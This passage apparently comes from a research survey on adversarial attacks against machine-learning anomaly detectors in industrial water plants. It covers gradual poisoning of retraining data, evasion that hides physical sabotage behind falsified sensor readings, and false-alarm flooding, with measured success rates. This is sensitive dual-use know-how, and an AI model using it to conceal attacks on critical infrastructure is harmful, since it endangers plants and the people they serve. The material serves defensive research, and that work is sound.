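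In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it every week, by 1% to 15% in the experiments. Each week, the operator removes the anomalies the detector found and retrains it on the rest of the data. But the previous week's chaff has made the detector slightly more tolerant, so more of the new chaff gets through. The faster schedules greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

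It was unclear at first whether this works in a plant. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that their detector resisted poisoning for all ten of the SWaT attacks they tried. Later that year, working with Biggio, they found that poisoning succeeded for most attacks. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It raised an alarm if the reconstruction error stayed above a threshold throughout a short window, and it retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

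The simpler of their two algorithms starts with normal readings and moves them halfway towards the planned attack. If the result raises an alarm, the algorithm tries a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the readings to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there, until the attack itself raises no alarm. The poisoned detector must also raise no alarms on normal data, because false alarms could reveal that something is wrong.

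Kravchik and colleagues tested this algorithm on seven SWaT attacks. It hid all seven when the model processed two time steps at once, and six when the model processed 10, 20 or 30. It needed between 1 and 39 batches of poisoned readings. Lowering the detection threshold made poisoning harder and often impossible, and they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false positives on the SWaT data.

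The two studies probably disagree partly because they built the attacks differently. The public dataset contains the false readings from each attack but not the true values, and attempts to reconstruct them were unreliable, so the later study simulated the attacks on normal data. It also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and each model covered only three or four sensors and actuators. A detector that monitored all 51 values might be harder to poison through a single sensor.

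Kloft and Laskov calculated how far gradual poisoning can go against a much simpler detector. It averages recent data points into a centre and raises an alarm for any point more than a radius $r$ away. The attacker wants to hide a harmful point outside this range, so they keep sending points that lie just inside it in the same direction. Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved after $i$ points, measured in radii, $n$ the number of points in the average, and $\nu$ the attacker's share of the traffic. Each of the attacker's points moves the centre forward by $1/n$, and each harmless point pulls it back by $D_i/n$ on average. Therefore

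$$E[D_{i+1}] = E[D_i] + \frac{\nu - (1-\nu)\,E[D_i]}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[D_i] \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. To hide an attack two radii from the original centre, they would have to move the centre by one radius, which requires controlling half of all traffic.

This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting harmless points. If the centre moves far enough for it to reject some of them, fewer points pull it back and the attacker makes faster progress. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the system reloads an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. The bound then becomes

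$$E[D_i] \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

which is about 0.063 radii for $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 1\%$. Both bounds also assume that harmless traffic keeps the same average, although operators retrain detectors precisely because it may not.

The rule limits evasion, but a false-alarm attacker who can push the false positive rate above $\alpha$ with harmless data of their own can stop the updates, and the detector then gradually goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which a detector trained on one recording from a testbed was useless on a later recording from the same testbed. The operator also has to know which alarms are false before applying the rule, which is harder when the attacker imitates real intrusions.

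## The two attacks written as mathematics for sequence models

A detector that takes one reading a second has 600 chances to raise an alarm during a ten-minute intrusion. An evader has to avoid an alarm on all 600 readings, whereas an attacker who wants a false alarm needs only one. The working definitions don't show this difference because they treat the detector's decision as a single event. Writing the attacks as formulas makes the difference explicit, and it affects what a defender has to prove against each attack.

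### State, score and threshold

Let $x_t$ be the data that arrive at step $t$, such as one second of readings from a plant. A sequence model keeps a state $h_t$, a summary of the stream so far, and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad s_t = f(h_t), \qquad \text{alarm at step } t \text{ if } s_t > \tau.$$

In the usual design, an LSTM's residuals feed a CUSUM, and the state consists of the LSTM's memory, its prediction for the next step and the running sum. The running sum is the score $s_t$. If every sensor has its own sum and limit, the score can be the largest ratio of sum to limit, with $\tau = 1$.

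Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be the stream without the attacker's changes and $x'$ an altered stream. The perturbation set $C(x)$ contains every altered stream the attacker could produce. Some alterations would make a harmful activity harmless or the reverse, so we split $C(x)$ into $C_1(x)$, the streams whose underlying activity does harm, and $C_0(x)$, those whose activity does none.

Evasion succeeds on a harmful stream $x$ if

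$$\text{some } x' \in C_1(x) \text{ has } s_t(x') \le \tau \text{ for every } t \le D.$$

The deadline $D$ is the last step at which an alarm would still help the defender. If a tank overflows after 20 minutes and staff need five minutes to close the valve, $D$ is the fifteenth minute. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, define damage as the plant's state entering an unsafe region, but they require the attack to stay hidden at every step, including those after the damage. This requirement suits an intruder who wants to come back, but a saboteur may not care what the detector does once the tank has overflowed.

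A false-alarm attack succeeds on a harmless stream $x$ if

$$\text{some } x' \in C_0(x) \text{ has } s_t(x') > \tau \text{ for at least one } t \le T,$$

and alert flooding succeeds if the score exceeds $\tau$ at $K$ or more steps in the same period. A sensible $K$ depends on how many alarms the staff can judge. For a detector that triggers an automatic shutdown, $K = 1$ is enough.

Jia and colleagues write a similar pair of conditions for their water-plant detector. On normal data, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the difference between prediction and observation reach a limit, and on attack data, for the smallest change that brings it below the limit. They find the change using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest. They step along it to cause a false alarm and in the opposite direction to evade detection, so the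 two attacks are symmetric at a single step. The symmetry breaks down because of $D$, $T$ and $K$, which their formulas do not include.

It can be hard to decide which streams belong in $C_0$ and which in $C_1$. Jia and colleagues recompute the ground truth after each change, using the operators' acceptable range for each sensor, so a reading above 1,100 mm in the first tank counts as an attack. They suspect that their heavier noise sometimes changed the label by pushing readings out of range. Under this rule, an altered reading of 1,150 mm is an attack even if the actual water level is 900 mm. If streams are instead labelled by harm, the label depends on whether the controller acts on the false reading.

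### Every step or any step

To prove that an attack is impossible, the defender has to prove the opposite of the attacker's condition. "Some change" then becomes "every change", and "every step" becomes "some step":

| | The attacker succeeds if | The defender has to prove that |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | some allowed change keeps the score at or below $\tau$ at every step up to $D$ | every allowed change leaves at least one step up to $D$ with a score above $\tau$ |
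| False alarm | some allowed change puts the score above $\tau$ at one step or more | no allowed change puts the score above $\tau$ at any step |
| Flooding | some allowed change puts the score above $\tau$ at $K$ steps or more | every allowed change does so at fewer than $K$ steps |

For evasion and false alarms, the defender's conditions are

$$\min_{x' \in C_1(x)} \; \max_{t \le D} \; s_t(x') > \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x' \in C_0(x)} \; \max_{t \le T} \; s_t(x') \le \tau.$$

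The second condition contains two maxima, which can go in either order. The defender can find the highest score an attacker could cause at step 1, then at step 2, and so on, and the proof holds if none exceeds $\tau$. The first condition mixes a minimum with a maximum, so their order matters. Suppose $\tau = 2$ and a two-step intrusion scores 3 at both steps. The attacker can make one of two changes. The first gives scores of 1 and 3, and the second gives 3 and 1. The attacker can hide either step but not both, so the detector always raises an alarm. A defender who examined each step separately would find a lowest possible score of 1 at both and wrongly conclude that the intrusion could go unnoticed.

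The defender can still prove detection by checking steps separately if there is one step at which no allowed change can hide the intrusion, and then needs no bound on any other step. Ruling out false alarms this way requires a sufficiently tight bound at every step.

Adding sensors has the same effect as adding steps. If a detector keeps an upward and a downward sum for each of 51 readings, an evader has to keep 102 sums within their limits every second, which is 61,200 conditions over ten minutes, while a false-alarm attacker has to break only one. Evasion is nowhere near 61,200 times harder, because the conditions overlap heavily and most are easy to meet. Even so, each added sensor creates another way to trigger an alarm, which the evader has to avoid and the false-alarm attacker can use.

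A guarantee against one attack can therefore fail to cover the other. *EcoDefender* (2025), a detector design for the gateways that connect small networked devices, defines a robust score as the lowest score that any change smaller than $\epsilon$ can produce. If $L$ limits how fast the score $F(x)$ can change with the input, the robust score is at least $F(x) - L\epsilon$. An input that scores more than $L\epsilon$ above the threshold therefore still raises an alarm after any such change, which rules out evasion. False alarms depend on the highest score that a change can produce, which is at most $F(x) + L\epsilon$ and which the robust score does not cover. The same $L$ would also rule out false alarms for harmless inputs that score at least $L\epsilon$ below the threshold. With $L = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a threshold of 1, the method can protect alarms that score above 1.2 and harmless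 inputs that score 0.8 or less, but it can prove nothing about inputs in between.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) offers the opposite guarantee, that its monitor will not warn about any input close enough to the training data. The monitor warns when the activity inside a vehicle's neural network is unlike what the training data produced. In a test, false positives fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions such as darkness or ice about as often as before. But some of the monitors with no false positives hardly ever raised a warning.

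A detector that never raises an alarm is immune to false-alarm attacks, and one that always raises an alarm is immune to evasion. A guarantee against one attack is therefore of little use unless we also know how the detector performs against the other.

No detector can have both guarantees if an attacker can turn a harmful stream and a harmless one into the same altered stream $x'$. If the detector raises an alarm on $x'$, the false-alarm attack succeeds, and if it does not, evasion succeeds. This happens when an attacker controls every channel of the detector's data and can send the same recording whether or not the tank is overflowing. A better model does not help, so the defender has to shrink the perturbation sets, for instance by adding a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

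### What a longer stream does for each attacker

Adding steps before the deadline can raise the maximum score but never lower it. If nothing else changes, a longer sequence therefore makes evasion harder, because the score must stay below the threshold at every step, and makes a false alarm easier to cause, because one step above the threshold is enough.

Noise complicates this because it makes a real detector raise accidental alarms too. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) measures how often this happens with the average run length, the mean number of steps until an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the average run length is 10,000 steps at one step a second, and accidental alarms occur independently, an evader who leaves the noise unchanged has a 94% chance of seeing no accidental alarm in ten minutes, but less than one chance in 5,000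 of seeing none in a whole day. For the same reason, a defender of a noisy plant cannot truthfully promise that a long stream will raise no alarms. A usable promise has to allow some number of alarms, $K$.

Tunga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evader. A zero-alarm attacker keeps the score at or below the threshold throughout. To do so, the attacker reads each true measurement before replacing it and can cancel its noise. A hidden attacker may raise alarms, but no more often than the detector's usual false ones. They report that hidden attacks can push a plant arbitrarily far from its proper state unless the operator adds other means of detection. This is probably because an alarm counts once however far the score exceeds the threshold, so the attacker can do almost anything during a step that raises one. Gualandi and Papadopoulos, in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth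 Attacks Against Control Systems*, study the worst case of such attacks for CUSUM detectors.

Hidden attacks also link the two problems. If somebody raises a detector's usual alarm rate from one a day to twenty, and the staff come to accept twenty as normal, a hidden attacker can trigger twenty times as many alarms without arousing suspicion.

The defender also gathers more evidence over time. A disguise that is slightly imperfect at each step may become obvious to a detector that examines the whole record after a million steps. Khazraei and Pajic therefore define stealth without reference to any particular detector. For a given detector, let $p^e_t$ be the probability that it misses the attack plus the probability that it raises a false alarm on normal data, after $t$ steps. Guessing at random gives $p^e_t = 1$. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can bring $p^e_t$ below $1 -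 \epsilon$ at any step. Earlier definitions limited the average evidence per step, so the total could keep growing until the attack became detectable. This definition limits the total itself, and the limit does not depend on $t$.

Some attacks meet even this standard. Khazraei and Pajic simulated a rod that a controller keeps balanced upright. The attacker knows the system completely, controls all the sensors, and reports the position of an imaginary rod that starts a tiny distance from the real one. The controller balances the imaginary rod, so the real one gets commands meant for a slightly different position. Because an upright rod is unstable, the gap between the two grows until the real rod falls. The residuals looked the same before and after the attack began. Khazraei and Pajic prove that this works whenever the plant is unstable without its controller and the controller stabilises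 it. A smaller starting gap makes the attack harder to detect and only delays the fall, so a longer stream helps the evader here.

### Choosing the perturbation set

A claim of robustness means little unless we know which changes it covers. Most research on attacks against image classifiers limits the size of the change, for example by letting no input value change by more than $\epsilon$, so that a person looking at the picture should not notice. Zizzo and colleagues point out that this makes less sense for a plant, where nobody judges by eye whether 26 channels of numbers seem natural. The attacker there is limited by which devices they control.

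Zizzo and colleagues therefore use a form of $L_0$ limit, which restricts how many values may change and places no limit on how much. An ordinary $L_0$ limit would let the attacker alter the level sensor in one second and a flow sensor in the next. Theirs works by whole sensors:

$$C(x) = \{x' : x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i} \text{ for every } t \text{ and every sensor } i \notin A, \text{ for some set } A \text{ with } |A| \le k\}.$$

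The attacker controls the sensors in $A$ and can report anything from them for as long as the attack lasts. A proof has to cover every possible $A$, while an attacker needs to find only one that works. With 12 sensors there are 220 ways to choose three, and with 26 channels there are 14,950 ways to choose four. Zizzo and colleagues start with the sensor that contributes most to the alarm, add others one at a time, then drop any that have become unnecessary. Because they do not try every combination, they may use more sensors than the attack needs.

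Valves and pumps need separate treatment because they have only a few possible settings. Jia and colleagues rescale every channel to between 0 and 1, so a pump is 0 or 1, and a valve is 0 while moving, 0.5 when closed and 1 when open. They allow sensor readings to change by 1% or 10%, valves by 0.5 and pumps by 1, since a pump can only switch fully on or off, and they clip the results to the range 0 to 1. Controllers also check fixed rules, such as that the inflow valve must be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level falls to 500 mm or below. An evader has to respect these rules, which removes many streams from $C_1(x)$. A false-alarm attacker may want to break one, since that also raises an alarm.

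Two other kinds of data call for other sets:

- **Events in a log.** An attacker can often add events but not delete them. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) models this with irrelevant system calls inserted into a program's record, at rates from 5% to 40%. Inserted events push the suspicious ones further apart, so a detector that reads a fixed number of events at a time may never have all of them in view. The paper reports results as F1 scores, which combine the two kinds of error, so a fall in the score does not show which attack the insertions would help.
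- **Changes in timing.** If a tank fills ten seconds later than usual, every reading during the rise differs from the expected one, although the curve has the same shape. A size limit treats this as a large change. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) bases its guarantee on dynamic time warping, a distance that stretches or compresses two series in time to line them up before comparing them.

The two attackers rarely have the same set of allowed input changes, because only the evader must ensure that the attack still does its harm. A 1% limit on the size of the changes might be realistic for an evader but much too strict for a false-alarm attacker.

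### Acting in real time

A researcher with a saved dataset can adjust the first reading after seeing the last. A real attacker can't. At step $t$ the detector has already processed the earlier readings, the later ones do not exist yet, and the only thing left to choose is the current change $\delta_t$. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, write this choice as

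$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=t}^{T} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how far the model's output at step $i$ is from the one the attacker wants. Past losses drop out of the sum because nothing can alter them. Future losses stay in, because $\delta_t$ changes the model's state and so affects all later outputs. But they depend on inputs that the attacker has not seen.

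They compared four ways of dealing with this:

- A **greedy** attacker ignores the future and minimises the current loss.
- A **clairvoyant** attacker knows all future inputs. This is impossible in practice and shows the best result one could hope for.
- A **predictive** attacker trains a second model to forecast the next inputs and plans against the forecast.
- An **IID** attacker uses randomly chosen past inputs in place of a forecast.

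On average, the predictive attack reached 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138% of the greedy attack's. The IID attack reached 93% of the predictive attack's rate, even though its forecasts were little better than noise. Most of the advantage over the greedy attack therefore seems to come from planning for the model's memory rather than from accurate forecasts. Forecasting too far ahead made the attack worse because it then relied on inaccurate forecasts.

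Joe and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. When they computed the changes using a copy with the same architecture but different parameters, the attack kept 63% of its strength on average in the classification tasks. The attack was too slow in only one of the three tasks they timed. Planning each step of the attack took 0.03 seconds for a model that predicts hospital deaths once an hour, but 0.25 seconds for one that steers a car from images arriving every 0.03 seconds. A plant that reports once a second would probably leave enough time.

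None of the six models was an intrusion detector, and how well the results carry over depends heavily on the success measure, which is the share of steps at which the model gives the output the attacker wants. On the hospital task, which has 48 steps, the predictive attack scored 0.85 and the greedy attack 0.52 at one setting. If the attacker wanted alarms, either attack would cause a flood of them. If the attacker wanted no alarms, the predictive attack would still leave about seven, and one is enough to expose an evader. An evader would do better to minimise the largest loss at any step than the sum over all steps. The framework allows this, but Joe and colleagues did not test it.

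The online constraint probably hinders the false-alarm attacker little. An attacker who controls a sensor can cause a large residual at once by reporting a value far from the expected one, and can try again a second later if that fails.

### How one altered reading spoils later predictions

A detector that predicts the next reading from earlier ones first compares an altered reading with its prediction, then uses that reading as part of the input to later predictions.

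A simple model predicts each water level as the last reported level plus the net inflow. The level is steady at 500 mm and the net inflow is zero. The attacker reports 503.1 mm for one second, and the sensor correctly reports 500 mm the next. The first residual is 3.1. The model then predicts 503.1, so the second residual is also 3.1, even though the reading is correct. With an allowance of $\kappa = 0.5$ and a threshold of $\tau = 5$, the running sum goes to 2.6 and then to 5.2, which raises an alarm. If the false value had not carried over into the prediction, the sum would not have risen above 2.6. A detector with separate sums for upward and downward errors, such as Jia and colleagues', would not add these two residuals.

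An LSTM can carry the error much further. Jia and colleagues' model reads the last 12 seconds, so a false reading affects the next 12 predictions. The model that Zizzo and colleagues attacked keeps its memory from one 100-step window to the next, so the effect has no fixed end.

This makes an evader's search awkward. The attacker adjusts a whole sequence of false readings so that each one matches the prediction made from those before it. But adjusting one reading changes the next prediction, so the target moves at every round of the search. Zizzo and colleagues plotted this for several flow sensors in the SWaT water plant. A step that reduced the error against the old target often increased it against the new one, and for one sensor the best move was opposite to the direction the gradient indicated. They had to use a method that tries several step sizes each time. They also started altering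 readings up to 400 seconds before the physical attack, so that the model's memory was already in a suitable state when the attack began.

A much easier attack on a single sensor is to run a copy of the detector's model and report exactly what it predicts. The residual on that sensor is then zero at every step. This needs no knowledge of the plant, but it does not hide the disagreement on other sensors.

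A running sum that stays high after an attack hinders the evader but can help the false-alarm attacker, since alarms may continue after the attacker has stopped. Jia and colleagues' formulas for the running sums include no reset. If an attacker holds the residual at 1.5 for one minute, with $\kappa = 0.5$, the sum reaches 60. If the normal residual afterwards is 0.2, the sum falls by only 0.3 a second and takes about three more minutes to return to the threshold of 5. A one-minute attack therefore produces about four minutes of alarm.

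Zizzo and colleagues clear the LSTM's memory after any window with an anomaly, so that the anomaly does not affect later predictions. But the model needs some data to settle after each reset. An attacker who keeps triggering alarms could keep it unsettled, and its predictions might then be poor enough to miss a real intrusion or raise further false alarms.

### A worked example with the running sum

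As an example, suppose the CUSUM rule has an allowance of $\kappa = 0.5$ and a threshold of $\tau = 5$, receives one reading per second, and resets to zero immediately after an alarm.

An evader who needs $T$ steps can add at most $\tau$ to the sum in that time. Spread evenly, this allows a constant residual of

$$r = \kappa + \frac{\tau}{T},$$

which is 0.55 over 100 steps. The sum then grows by 0.05 a second and reaches exactly 5 at the end, without exceeding it. The evader can also take the $\tau$ at once, with a residual of 5.5 in the first second and 0.5 in each of the others. Tunga and colleagues' zero-alarm attack on CUSUM detectors follows this pattern. The total is 55 in both cases. In the simple water-level model above, where each prediction starts from the last reported level, these errors add up, so after 100 seconds the reported level is 55 mm away from the true one.

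If a false-alarm attacker holds the residual at 1.5, the sum grows by 1 a second, equals the threshold after five seconds and exceeds it after six. The sum then resets, so the detector raises 600 alarms an hour. In Murguia and Ruths's version (*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, 2017), the reset takes a separate one-second step, so the alarms come every seven seconds, or about 514 an hour.

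The value $\kappa + \tau/T$ is the boundary for both attackers. A constant residual at or below it raises no alarm within $T$ steps, and one above it does. Moving the boundary therefore helps one of them:

| Allowance $\kappa$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Residual an evader can hold for 100 steps | False alarms an hour at a residual of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.55 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.60 | about 327 |
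| 0.25 | 5 | 0.30 | 720 |

Doubling the threshold looks worthwhile because it nearly halves the number of false alarms and gives the evader only 9% more residual. A slower evader gains even less. Over an hour, the total residual rises only from 1,805 to 1,810, because almost all of it comes from the allowance. Tunga and colleagues similarly find that, for stable plants, how far a zero-alarm attacker can shift the plant in the long run depends on the allowance and not on the threshold. A fast evader gains more. In a ten-second attack, it can use a residual of 1.0 at the lower threshold and 1.5 at the higher one.

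The higher threshold also helps less against false alarms if the attacker can cause larger residuals. A residual above $\kappa + \tau$ raises an alarm every second, so a residual of 11 gives 3,600 alarms an hour at either threshold. An attacker who fully controls the sensor can easily report such a value, so the higher threshold helps only if the size of the attacker's changes is limited.

Halving the allowance, as in the last row, is a much stronger measure against evasion, and it adds only 120 alarms an hour to the false-alarm attacker's total. However, ordinary noise limits how far the operator can lower the allowance. Murguia and Ruths show that if the allowance is too small for the noise, the sum drifts upwards until it raises an alarm, however high the threshold. A model with more accurate predictions therefore lets the operator set a lower $\kappa$.

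Operators usually choose these numbers from a target false alarm rate, which also determines how much an evader can do without being detected. In an example from *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019), a detector that tests each step separately was set for 5% false alarms, assuming normally distributed noise. When extreme values were more common than that, the rate was 29.81%. A higher threshold cut it to 0.83%, but according to the paper, stealthy attackers could then do more damage.

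Comparisons between detectors are therefore hard to interpret unless their false-alarm rates match. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), an attacker distorts a model's forecasts while keeping a detector's score under its threshold. Per unit of change to the input, the attacker caused a forecasting error of 0.35 against a neural-network detector and 0.45 against a simpler one. The paper concludes that the neural network gives stronger protection. But the neural network's threshold allowed four or five false alarms a month, while the simpler detector's allowed two or three a year, so some of the advantage may come from the stricter threshold.

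## Evasion attacks on sequence-based detectors: what experiments found

An attacker who alters a sensor reading must mislead the controller and evade the detector with the same false value. Kravchik and Shabtai tried this in 2019 against an autoencoder that monitored the SWaT water plant. According to Zizzo and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai found no false data that did both, even though the attacker knew everything about the detector and the plant's future states.

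Most of the other water-plant experiments from 2019 to 2021 placed the attacker between the controllers and the detector. This position is easier because the false data only have to hide a physical attack, and these attacks largely worked. A 2025 study of detectors in cars returned to the harder position and found that attacks that escaped detection often no longer had any effect.

### Silencing every alarm

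Zizzo and colleagues set the strictest standard for evasion, under which the detector must raise no alarm on any monitored channel from the start of the physical attack to its end. Their LSTM was among the stronger published detectors for SWaT, and they tightened its limits using only stretches of data free from the after-effects of earlier attacks. One version monitored 12 continuous sensors and the other 26 channels, including pumps and valves. They counted SWaT's 36 attacks as 34 because two pairs ran back to back.

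Without evasion, the 12-sensor version detected 24 of the 34 attacks and the 26-channel version detected 29. The false data completely hid 23 of those 24 attacks and 27 of those 29. It failed to completely hide the other three because of sensor noise that the attacker could not predict.

The five attacks that the 26-channel version missed on its own do not count as successful evasions. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, Kim, Yun and Kim (2019) examined the SWaT attacks their own detector missed and found that some had changed nothing in the plant. One opened a valve that does not appear in the data, another acted on a tank that was already full, and a third tried to start pumps that a mechanical interlock kept off. All three are among the five, as is a fourth attack that had only a small effect.

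To hide the rest, Zizzo and colleagues used two methods, alone or together. The prediction attack sends the detector its own forecasts, and the optimisation attack searches for false readings that keep the alarm sums on all channels under their limits. Changing one reading during this search also changes later predictions, as the simple water-level model shows. With no net inflow, the model predicts that each level will equal the last reported one, so if the attacker reports 500, 504 and 510 mm, the residuals are 4 and 6. Changing the second reading to 500 removes the first residual but raises the second to 10, because the model now predicts 500 for the third reading. Each extra compromised sensor adds shifts of this kind, which is why the search often went better when it started from the prediction attack's output.

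In the 12-sensor setting, the prediction attack alone hid ten of the 23 attacks, and it needs no knowledge of the plant or the alarm rule. Hiding nine more required both methods, and hiding the other four required optimisation alone. The optimisation attack assumes much more, because the attacker must know how the plant will evolve over the whole attack, apart from the noise. To leave room for that noise, the search aimed for 90% of the alarm limit, or 95% with 26 channels.

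### How many channels it takes

On average, the attacker had to compromise 2.87 sensors in the setting with 12 sensors and 3.74 channels in the setting with 26 channels. In the 12-sensor setting, ten attacks needed one compromised sensor and seven needed two. The most any attack needed was ten, for a tank overflow followed directly by a second attack. The number depends mostly on how many sensors raise alarms during the physical attack. Attacks that raised alarms on fewer than six sensors needed 1.4 compromised sensors on average, and the others needed 5.63.

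Altering one sensor's reading can be enough to hide an attack that raises alarms on several, because the LSTM predicts every channel from all of them. In one attack, a falsely high level reading makes the plant drain a tank, and the detector raises alarms on two level sensors and two flow meters. Altering only that level reading in the detector's data also changed the model's predictions for the other three sensors, and all four residuals stayed under their limits.

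Replaying old recordings is a much cruder way to hide an attack. Against the 26-channel version, it required compromising 10.26 channels on average and failed to hide six attacks. It hid only two attacks from the 12-sensor version.

Erba and colleagues compared replay with two attacks of their own on an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The white-box attacker knows the detector. At each time step, this attacker finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats this until the average error is low enough or the attempts run out. The black-box attacker records normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. When the physical attack begins, the attacker feeds the abnormal readings to this network, which outputs similar readings that look normal.

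They tested all three on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensor channels, and on WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82. The figures are the share of time steps under attack at which the detector still raised an alarm:

| | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all channels | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box attack, all channels | 0.14 | 0.07 |
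| Black-box attack, all channels | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one controller's channels | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box attack, one controller's channels | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box attack, one controller's channels | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every channel needs no machine learning, because replay works at least as well as the other attacks. Results are more mixed when the attacker controls fewer channels. Replay backfired below 95% of channels in the BATADAL tests where the researchers chose the channels to suit the attacker. When the attacker instead controlled only the channels wired to one controller, replay on BATADAL did almost as well as the two more sophisticated attacks. On WADI, replay barely helped, while the white-box attack brought the detection rate down to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 sensors.

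At a rate of 0.12, a ten-minute attack with one reading a second would still set off about 72 seconds of alarms, and a single alarm may be enough to expose the intruder. The averages might also combine some attacks that the detector missed completely with others that it still caught. Zizzo and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence that an intruder can stay hidden, and Erba and colleagues' are better evidence of how little an attacker needs to know.

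### How much the attacker has to know

Zizzo and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only a close copy of the detector. They trained a second LSTM with the same architecture and data, and fed it the false readings they had prepared for the first. In the 12-sensor setting, 18 of the 23 attacks hidden from the first LSTM were also hidden from the second. In the 26-channel setting, 15 of 27 were.

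Only two of the 19 sequences that used the prediction attack failed against the second model, compared with three of the four that used optimisation alone. Optimisation stops as soon as the sums are just under the limit, so they can easily exceed it under a slightly different model. The prediction attack leaves much smaller residuals.

Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker has no copy of the detector and never sees its output. The attack works because any model trained on a plant's normal behaviour learns roughly the same relationships between sensors, so readings that one model classifies as normal tend to be classified as normal by others. The same false BATADAL data lowered the detection rates of an LSTM and a convolutional network, and the LSTM was the most vulnerable of the three detectors.

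This attacker needs little data. With 5% of the normal WADI recordings, about 16 hours, the attack cut the detection rate to 0.24. The rate was higher, 0.31, when the attacker had all the recordings, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. An attacker who could read and change only one controller's channels did worse, but still cut the rate to 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL.

Both attacks were fast enough to keep up with WADI's readings, which arrived once a second. The black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds per time step and the white-box attack 0.6 seconds. Erba and colleagues also ran both on the live testbed, using all 62 recorded channels. They carried out five physical manipulations lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none with it. In seven hours of normal running beforehand, it had raised two false alarms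 of ten minutes each, so it was not simply insensitive.

Even simpler data can defeat some detectors. *No Need to Know Physics*, by two of the same researchers, tested precomputed patterns on four published detectors that look for anomalies in a plant's process data. Three could no longer detect anomalies reliably, and the fourth resisted the attacks. Earlier research had expected the detectors to withstand some of the attacks that succeeded. The paper concludes that a detector can score well on recorded attacks without having reliably learned the plant's physics.

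### A fall in accuracy made mostly of false alarms

Jia and colleagues found that noise on sensors and actuators cut the accuracy of their LSTM-and-CUSUM detector on SWaT from 89.40% to 28.84%. Their attacker knows the model completely and tries both to hide attacks and to cause false alarms in the same run, so the fall in accuracy combines both kinds of success.

Precision $P$ and recall $R$ make it possible to separate the two. If $\pi$ is the share of seconds that count as attack, missed attacks make up $\pi(1-R)$ of all seconds and false alarms make up $\pi(R/P - R)$, so

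$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\,(1 + R/P - 2R).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the last two columns, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded:

| Noise on SWaT data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Missed attack seconds | False-alarm seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 8% | 2% |
| 1% on sensors | 52.38% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 28% | 19% |
| 10% on sensors | 48.78% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 29% | 22% |
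| 1% on sensors, plus actuators | 51.85% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 25% | 23% |
| 10% on sensors, plus actuators | 28.84% | 0.12 | 0.84 | 2% | 69% |

Nearly all the errors behind the 28.84% are false alarms, and the detector caught almost the same share of attack seconds as before, so the result provides almost no evidence about evasion. The rows with noise on sensors alone are more relevant, because the detector missed nearly half of the attack seconds, up from about one in seven, though it still raised alarms during the rest.

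On WADI, the noise helped the detector catch more attacks. With actuators included, recall rose from 0.70 to about 0.95, while precision fell from 0.62 to about 0.33. The detector treated the switching of a pump or valve as a large change, which it is.

The rows are also hard to compare because Jia and colleagues recomputed the ground truth after each change. The formula implies that about 60% of seconds counted as attack without noise, about 70% with 10% noise on the sensors, and about 11% with the heaviest noise. The rise is consistent with their suspicion that noise pushed some readings out of the acceptable range, but that does not explain the drop.

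In their other, more informative experiment, the rule checkers, which enforce the fixed rules in SWaT's controllers, caught 88.12% of the samples with the heaviest noise. The neural detector's accuracy on the remaining samples was 86.11%, close to its normal level, so hardly any noise evaded both. Of the samples that the checkers caught, 71.28% broke a single rule, which requires two particular pumps to be off within two seconds of a water-quality reading falling below 240. Noise can only flip a pump between on and off, so it easily breaks this kind of rule by accident.

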